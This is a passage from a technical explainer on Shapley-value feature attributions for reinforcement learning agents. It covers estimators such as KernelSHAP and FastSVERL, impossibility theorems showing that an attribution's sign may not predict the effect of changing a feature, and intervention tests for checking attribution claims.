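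KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights and fits only those, so its result depends on which coalitions it draws. In the van example, the only coalitions it can draw are speed alone and ice alone. Fitting only the first gives speed an attribution of +0.85, fitting only the second gives −0.50, and fitting a mixture gives a weighted average of the two. The random error is therefore the same as with sampled orders. Errors in the coalition values add to this error, as before.

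*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) compared KernelSHAP with a version proved to be unbiased. The original has no such proof, but its measured bias was negligible and its random error was much smaller than the unbiased version's. The paper also proposed drawing each coalition together with its complement, the set of all other features. For the van, one such pair gives exactly +0.175. On four tabular datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 13.7.

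Covert and Lee estimate the standard error of KernelSHAP by running several smaller estimates and scaling down their variance in proportion to the sample size. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. This works well for a bar chart but can leave the signs of small attributions uncertain. The gap for the van is 2.2, so the rule allows a standard error of 0.022, and an attribution estimated at 0.03 could actually be negative.

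For some networks, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the exact marginal Shapley value. The algorithm divides the coalitions into groups, bounds the feature's possible effect within each group, and splits the groups further to tighten the bounds. Once both bounds are on the same side of zero, the sign is certain for the chosen background.

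Enumerating every coalition ran out of memory above 20 features. The new algorithm found exact values for 25 features in about five minutes. For a network with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to narrow the limits to their midpoint plus or minus 10% of the network's output. It failed to find tight limits on three other datasets, and Boetius and colleagues did not test it on agents.

### FastSVERL, step by step

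All these methods start from scratch for every state. Beechey and Şimşek presented an alternative called FastSVERL at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. It trains neural networks that can then output attributions for any state immediately. For behaviour attributions, it works as follows:

1. Train a characteristic model. This network takes an action and a state from the agent's experience, with placeholders for the unknown features, and learns to predict $\pi(s,a)$ with the smallest squared error. Its best prediction is the conditional average, which is the coalition's worth $v(C)$.
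2. Train a Shapley model. This second network takes the full state and an action and outputs one number $\hat\phi_i$ per feature. Its loss is the KernelSHAP regression, averaged over states and actions:
$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$
3. Correct the total. If the outputs do not add up to $\pi(s,a) - v(\emptyset)$, add an equal share of the difference to each one.

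The correction can change the sign of a small attribution. If 16 outputs add up to 0.48 too much, the correction lowers each by 0.03, so an attribution of +0.02 becomes −0.01 and a correct zero becomes −0.03.

Prediction attributions use the value estimate in place of $\pi(s,a)$. Outcome attributions need another network to estimate the return when the agent observes only some features in the explained state. This network learns from rewards, much as in Q-learning, using either new episodes or stored ones.

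Beechey and Şimşek also trained the Shapley model without the characteristic model. The Shapley model then learns from the action probability in one random stored state that matches the known features. Each probability is noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, omitting the characteristic model halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values.

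### Old data and agents that are still learning

If the agent cannot collect new experience, FastSVERL uses stored states from earlier policies. This can change the sign of an attribution, as with the van's summer and winter logs. A larger sample of the same data only makes the wrong sign look more certain.

Ideally, each stored state would have a weight equal to how often the current policy visits it, divided by how often it occurs in the stored data. These frequencies are usually unknown, so FastSVERL uses a ratio of action probabilities:

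$$w_t = \frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the earlier policy that took the stored action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

This is a weak substitute. The loss depends on the stored state but not on the stored action, and the average weight over the actions that the earlier policy might have taken is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(s_t,a)\,\frac{\pi(s_t,a)}{\pi_t(s_t,a)} = 1$$

provided the earlier policy sometimes took every action that the current one takes. On average, the weights therefore leave each old state with as much influence as before.

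FastSVERL also normalizes the weights by dividing them by their sum within each training batch, which may explain why they helped in the experiments. In a small gridworld, unnormalized weights gave larger errors than no weights, while normalized weights gave the smallest errors. In the small Mastermind game, weighting reduced the error but was still less accurate than using new data from the current policy.

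While an agent is still learning, FastSVERL keeps training its explanation networks on the same data as the agent. Beechey and Şimşek tested this with 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates of the explanation networks per update of the agent. The error stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 updates, but with 1 or 2 it jumped when the agent suddenly improved. An attribution's sign read at that moment might reflect the previous policy.

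### What the accuracy figures leave out

The main accuracy tests used a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic model, the outcome characteristic model and the outcome attributions. Attributions were less accurate when the Shapley model learned from an approximate characteristic model instead of exact values.

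FastSVERL's experiments report only average error, not how many attributions have the wrong sign. The average can be low even when many signs are wrong, because estimating an attribution of +0.05 as −0.05 gives a squared error of only 0.01.

In games with 24 to 36 features, both networks for behaviour settled after roughly a million updates, and larger games did not need noticeably more. Exact values are unavailable for games this large, so Beechey and Şimşek report the training loss and warn that it does not measure accuracy. Even perfect attributions have a loss above zero if features interact; for the van on ice, it would be $0.675^2 \approx 0.46$.

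The paper lists further limits: the experiments cover only discrete actions, continuous states are harder because stored experience covers them sparsely, and user studies are still needed to find out when the approximations become unreliable.

### Bias that more samples do not remove

An error bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper about reranking and pruning context, shows why more samples are not always enough. If a learned characteristic function is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ for every coalition, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every feature's attribution satisfies

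$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \leq B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{m}} + 2\epsilon$$

where $B$ limits the size of a single change. The first term shrinks with more orders. The second does not, because each change is the difference between two coalition values that could both be wrong by $\epsilon$. A standard error from sampled orders covers only the first term, so the interval can be narrow and still be centred on the wrong number.

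Sampling feature orders and background states directly avoids this bias for marginal values. Conditional values usually need a model of which states are likely given the known features. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) separates the resulting error in the same way, into a random part that shrinks with more samples from the model and a part due to a wrong model that does not.

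Using only stored states that match exactly can also fail. If every feature is continuous, probably no other stored state matches $s$ on even one feature. The estimated value of every nonempty coalition is then $f(s)$, so all $n$ features get the same attribution, $(f(s)-v(\emptyset))/n$, and therefore the same sign, regardless of how the network uses them.

Networks that predict attributions can also be badly wrong for a single input. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) show a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. The network that predicted the attributions missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

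To find unreliable attributions, Monteiro Paes and colleagues train the network that predicts them several times with different random seeds and measure how much the results vary. A simple version for signs is to count how many of the trained networks agree. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the networks all learn from the same data and could share a bias. Where an explanation looks unreliable, the researchers combine the predicted attributions with sampled ones.

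## Whether a sign predicts the effect of changing a feature

Even an attribution with no estimation error can mislead someone who wants to change a feature. Suppose a drone's altitude has an attribution of +1 for the value of flying on. The +1 compares the present altitude with the altitudes in all the background states, most of which may be far from the present one, so it does not imply that flying a little lower would reduce this value.

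*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that the sign of an attribution can fail to predict the effect of changing a feature for a broad class of methods, including marginal Shapley values.

### The same attribution for opposite effects

Suppose the altitude ranges from 0 to 10 metres and the background states are spread evenly over this range. The drone is at 5 metres, where the value is 5, and an engineer wants to know how a change of up to 1 metre would affect the value. The table describes four possible value functions. Between 4 and 6 metres, the value rises by 1 per metre in two of them and falls by 1 per metre in the other two. Below 4 metres, all four are flat.

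| Between 4 and 6 m | Slope above 6 m | Average value | Attribution of altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | −1.25 | 4 | +1 |
| Rises | +1.25 | 6 | −1 |
| Falls | −1.25 | 4 | +1 |
| Falls | +1.25 | 6 | −1 |

The attribution is the current value, 5, minus the average, so it is +1 if the average is 4 and −1 if the average is 6. Here the slope above 6 metres determines the sign, and the slope around the drone doesn't affect it. If the value is flat above 6 metres, the average is 5 and the attribution is 0, although moving the drone one metre still changes the value by one point.

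The general proof uses the same construction. Let $g$ describe how the output depends on feature $j$ near its present value $x_j$, and let $f_j$ extend $g$ to all values of the feature. If the output is a sum of one such term per feature, the attribution is again $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the background states. This average also depends on values of the feature far from $x_j$, so changing the slope of $f_j$ there can give the feature any attribution without changing $g$. The construction does not require feature interactions, correlations or sampling error.

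### What the theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that maps the attributions to a probability $h$ of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all functions for which that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis among all functions for which the alternative is true.

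In the table, a rising and a falling function both have an attribution of +1, so any rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for both. Its specificity is therefore at most $1-h$ and its sensitivity at most $h$, which gives

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the attributions already achieves a total of 1. Letting the rule use the size of the attribution as well as its sign, and the attributions of all the other features, does not help.

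The theorem has conditions on both the method and the function. The method must satisfy completeness (another name for the efficiency axiom) and a property that Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. Linearity means that if a function is a sum of one term per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term and background values. Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a path from a reference input to the current one, also has them under mild smoothness conditions.

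Conditional Shapley values lack the second property when features are correlated. For example, the warehouse robot's unused status light received credit for the battery. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional values but leave the proof to future work. If the features are independent, the same construction works for both versions of Shapley values.

The feature must also be able to vary around its present value, and some background states must lie outside the range of changes being considered. Finally, the function must come from a class that contains the counterexamples, which join straight lines to the chosen behaviour near $x_j$. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The problem does not arise if the function is known to be linear, because the sign of a marginal attribution then shows whether moving the feature towards its average would raise or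 lower the output.

Binary features also escape this construction. If a feature is 1 now and is 1 in a fraction $p$ of the background states, its marginal attribution in an additive function is

$$\phi_j = (1-p)\bigl(f_j(1) - f_j(0)\bigr)$$

which always has the correct sign for switching the feature off. For binary features, wrong signs in the marginal version therefore come from interactions, as with the van's speed on ice.

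For an additive function, a feature's marginal attribution correctly predicts how much the output falls on average when a random background value replaces the feature's present value. In the first row of the table, a random altitude lowers the value from 5 to 4 on average, which matches the attribution of +1. The engineer asked instead about a change of one metre.

### How often the sign is wrong

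The theorem concerns the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity both depend on the least favourable function, so a rule that reads the sign correctly for 99% of the networks people train could still score zero on both. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages, first for a very simple family of functions and then for trained networks.

The simple functions have the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues compare the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. They conclude that the signs differ for between a quarter and a half of the functions if the average of $X^n$ over the background lies between ½ and 1.

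Their proof also requires the background values of $x$ to average zero, although the proposition does not mention this. Without that condition, the result can be very different. With $n = 2$ and the single reference value 0.8, the average of $X^2$ is 0.64, which is in the required range. The attribution is

$$f(1) - f(0.8) = 0.36a - 0.2$$

and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ only if $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.556, which happens about 2% of the time. A reference close to the present state makes the attribution a nearly local comparison, so it usually agrees with the local slope.

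Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on five standard tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset with different random seeds and took 20 test examples. For each feature they examined, they made 20 copies of the example with the feature raised or lowered by up to 10% of its range. They then compared the average output for the raised values with that for the lowered values.

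The attribution had to predict which average was higher. An attribution above a threshold counted as predicting an increase, and the researchers tried 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all cases. Results were similar when the researchers changed features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of their range.

A second test used only the size of each attribution to predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature. A feature counted as important if changing it made the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were again mostly near chance.

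Simpler methods, such as the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. The gradient is the network's slope at the present input, and LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs near that input. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The image results are weaker evidence against exact Shapley values because the researchers had to approximate those values by hiding groups of pixels, while the test changed one pixel at a time. For the tabular data, they used KernelSHAP with 100 background samples, which should be less of a problem. None of the networks controlled an agent, so these experiments do not show how often signs are wrong in reinforcement learning.

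### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the network on the relevant inputs. This is often easy for changes to a network's input. Suppose a feature can rise by up to 0.05 and the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output differs from its original value by at least 0.01 at some point in this range, it also differs at every point less than 0.01 from there. Five evaluations, in steps of 0.01, will therefore detect any change of at least 0.01.

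The limit on how fast the output changes is essential, since a very narrow spike could otherwise fit between any two evaluations. Knowing this limit doesn't make the attributions reliable, because Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples can satisfy it. Moving many features together takes many more evaluations. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 to detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90% of the time.

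Testing single changes still takes much less computation than calculating exact attributions. Each square in the 4×4 Minesweeper game has four possible values, so changing each of the 16 squares to its three other values takes only 48 runs of the network, while exact Shapley values require evaluating 65,536 coalitions. Many of the 48 changed boards could never occur, but an engineer can leave those out.

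The gradient takes even less compute, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. It can't show the effect of larger ones. In the altitude example, it gives the correct direction for a change of one metre but not for a climb to 10 metres.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turn direct queries into a score for people who want to reverse a decision. A feature's score is the fraction of its possible changes that lead to the desired result:

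$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\text{number of reachable inputs with the desired result}}{\text{number of reachable inputs}}$$

An input is reachable if someone can get to it by changing feature $j$ and anything that necessarily changes with it. In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. Having two loans or none would lead to approval, but having one would not, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Adding a guarantor scores 1. The applicant can't change their age, so no possible approval counts toward the score for age.

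They also show a real model's refusal in which the four features with the largest SHAP values were either impossible to change or would not reverse the decision on their own. Two other features, monthly income and the number of credit lines, could reverse it on their own. For an agent, the desired result could be a different action. A score of zero for every feature would mean either that nothing can change the action or that several features have to change together.

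### Later impossibility results

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much one explanation reveals about a function. They start with all the functions that could have produced the observed output, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is less complex, meaning it is less able to fit random labels.

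By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for trees of limited depth. Günther and colleagues conclude that, for complex functions, such explanations provide no tangible information. That is stronger than their definition supports, because an uninformative explanation can still rule out some functions, even if the set that remains is no simpler.

As remedies, they suggest that the developer either disclose that the function is simple or changes slowly, or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. An engineer could check whether an agent's explanation holds in this way by recalculating the attribution in nearby states. That would show whether the sign is stable, but a stable sign could still disagree with the effect of changing the feature. In the first row of the altitude table, for example, the attribution remains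 positive between about 4 and 7.6 metres, but the value starts to fall at 6 metres.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of individual ones. Its comparison with Bilodeau and colleagues is partly unfair, because it describes their theorem as relying on complex functions with many linear pieces, while the functions in the altitude example have only three.

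### The Minesweeper check

In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues followed up one attribution with another instead of changing a feature. They trained their agent with Q-learning on a board with two hidden mines and about 175,000 possible states. The agent loses a point if it opens a mine, and the game ends.

The explanations cover two successive moves, in which the agent opens square (4,2), revealing a clue, and then opens (4,4). After the first move, the clue at (4,2) is the only one that shows where the second mine is, and it has the largest attribution for the actual return. The unopened squares with mines have negative attributions.

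Beechey and colleagues suggest that the signs are negative because seeing that a mined square is unopened might make the agent more likely to open it. They rightly add that this needs checking, so they calculated how much each square contributes to the probability of opening that same square. The unopened squares had positive attributions in both states, which they take as support for their explanation.

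However, the second attribution could not have been negative. The agent can open only unopened squares, so the probability of opening square $q$ is zero in every state where $q$ is already open. Let $v(C)$ be the average probability of opening $q$ when the features in $C$ are known. Learning that $q$ is unopened removes only states where this probability is zero, so

$$v(C \cup \{q\}) = \frac{v(C)}{P(q \text{ is unopened} \mid s_C)} \geq v(C)$$

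This holds for every coalition and every policy. The square's attribution is an average of these changes, so it cannot be negative. A safe unopened square would also pass the check, as would a mined square whose negative outcome attribution had some other cause.

The outcome game uses the behaviour game's action probabilities, so the two attributions are not independent. An error in those probabilities, or an unsuitable choice of background states, could affect both. Their agreement would be better evidence if they came from separate data and the second could have contradicted the first.

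A more direct test would play out the situations that the outcome attribution averages over. The steps would be:

1. Start from the second board and hide some of the clues from the agent for this move.
2. Choose the agent's action from its usual behaviour on boards that match what remains visible.
3. Run many games in which the agent knows that the mined square is unopened, and many in which this is hidden too.
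4. Record which mine, if any, the agent opens in each game.

If Beechey and colleagues are right, knowing that the square is unopened should cause extra losses because the agent opens that mine. If the extra losses come mainly from the other mine, their explanation is wrong, even though both attributions have the expected signs.

This would still test an agent with missing information. The agent being explained sees the whole board and opens (4,4), so the negative attribution is no reason to expect it to open a mine in this state.

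### Experiments that change what agents see

Hilton and colleagues ran a stronger check in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They coloured positive and negative value attributions on images from CoinRun, a platform game, and used the colours to work out which hazards the network recognised. They then edited the network to make the agent blind to some of those hazards, and the agent failed more often because of them. The attributions could have failed this test, since editing an irrelevant part of the network would have had little effect.

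In the same year, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested claims that people had drawn from saliency maps of Atari agents. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey and colleagues changed objects in the games and found that the results often did not support the claims. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

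Engelhardt and colleagues tested SHAP by replacing one feature at a time with its average value. They found that features with larger average attributions usually caused larger losses of return when replaced. They discarded the signs of the attributions before comparing, so the experiment could not show whether a positive or negative sign was correct. Several of its details still matter for anyone who wants to test signs.

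In Hopper, the original agent earned about 3,660 points with all its features. Engelhardt and colleagues also trained new agents with one feature missing from the start. These agents earned around 3,000 points or more, except when the missing feature was the torso angle, the thigh angle, or the speed at which the foot rotates. The original agent depended on nearly all its features, but new agents could learn to do fairly well when most of these features were removed one at a time. Testing whether the task requires a feature therefore means retraining without it, because removing a feature from a trained agent only shows whether that agent depends on it.

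Averages can also hide what an intervention does. When the researchers hid the angle of the swimmer's front tip, some episodes went very well and others very badly, so the average return fell between the two and described neither. The agent could still observe how fast the tip was turning, but this speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so the agent had to guess which end it was at. If it guessed wrong, it came to a complete standstill.

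Hiding several features together also often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone had little effect. This can happen when features carry the same information, like the direction and distance on the road signs.

Holding a feature at its average for a whole episode also affects many decisions, not just one. The first altered action leads to a different state, where the agent keeps choosing actions with the feature hidden. The final return includes all these effects, whereas an attribution explains an output in one state. To test the attribution itself, an engineer would have to change the feature in that state alone and measure the change in that output.

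### How people read the numbers

Researchers also commonly misread an attribution as the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to analyze eligibility rules for clinical trials. Liu and colleagues concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. A value of zero does not establish this, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, and so can differences between a single feature's effect and its average.

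Data scientists also have trouble with these tools. Kaur and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that data scientists who used SHAP and another kind of explanation trusted the tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. The study did not involve reinforcement learning agents, whose attributions are arguably harder to read because a sign can refer to an estimate, an action or a return.

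A study could detect this kind of mistake by showing people a signed attribution, asking them what would happen if the feature changed, and then making the change to count the correct predictions. Asking people only whether the explanation seems clear would not reveal the mistake. The study would also need a control group that sees no attributions, because people may be able to guess the answer from the situation alone. The reward-decomposition study by Anderson and colleagues is useful evidence about explanations, but it did not test whether people can read feature signs.

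### A test for one agent

The same approach works for testing an engineer's reading of a sign. The test should start with a specific claim, because the four causal questions about a feature can have different answers. "The headwind counts against flying low" is too vague, because it could mean that removing the headwind would raise the estimated value of flying low, make the drone fly low more often, or increase the return.

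The drone from the earlier example shows how to separate these claims. In state (1,1), with a headwind and a charging point, flying low has an estimated value of −2 and flying high −6. Suppose these estimates are accurate, and that an incorrect wind reading affects only the present decision. The engineer can then change the sensor reading and the real wind separately:

| Wind reading | Real wind | Estimated value of flying low | Action | Return |
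|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind | Headwind | −2 | Fly low | −2 |
| Calm | Headwind | +2 | Fly low | −2 |
| Headwind | Calm | −2 | Fly low | +2 |
| Calm | Calm | +2 | Fly low | +2 |

The headwind reading has an attribution of −2 for flying low, and replacing it with a calm reading raises the estimate. The drone flies low with either reading, so the attribution is not evidence that it avoids flying low in a headwind. The real wind changes the return by 4 points whatever the sensor reads, but a correct reading doesn't improve the return here because it doesn't change the action.

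A test of any agent can follow the same pattern:

1. **State the change and the prediction.** Name the state, the feature's present and new values, and the quantity that should change. For example, changing the battery reading from 80% to 20% should lower the estimated value of leaving the dock.
2. **Change only the input.** Keep the other inputs the same and record the values or probabilities of all the actions, since one action's value is not enough to explain a choice. Try several new values of the feature, because the direction of the effect may vary. If the input could not occur in practice, mark the result as a test of the network only.
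3. **Change the environment.** In a simulator, start from the same state and make the corresponding physical change. Let other features respond as they normally would, as the warehouse robot's status light does when its battery drains.
4. **Measure the action and the return separately.** Record the next action, then run many episodes to measure the return. Use the same random events with and without the change where possible, and report how the returns are distributed as well as their average.
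5. **Include cases where the prediction should fail.** Change a feature that should have no effect, and test states in which the claimed effect should disappear or reverse. If the supposed effect appears in all these cases too, the claim is wrong or the test is not measuring what it should.
6. **Change features together.** If several features may carry the same information, test them in combination before concluding that none of them matters.

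To support a claim about signs in general, the engineer should choose the test states before seeing the results and take them from separate episodes, because neighbouring states within an episode are usually very similar. If each prediction has two equally likely outcomes, random guessing gets at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time.

A simple rule may be a better comparison than equal odds. If lowering the battery reading reduces the value in 80% of states, always predicting a reduction is right about 16 times out of 20 without using any attribution. The signs are useful for predicting the effect of a change only if they are more accurate than such rules.

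A claim about a training method also requires several trained agents. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a credit model that was retrained 20 times on the same data with different random seeds. SHAP ranked income first in about half of the runs and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. That result concerns rankings, but it is a good reason to repeat tests of signs after retraining. A sign that is correct for one agent and wrong for the next may describe the first agent accurately, but it is weak evidence about the method that trained both.
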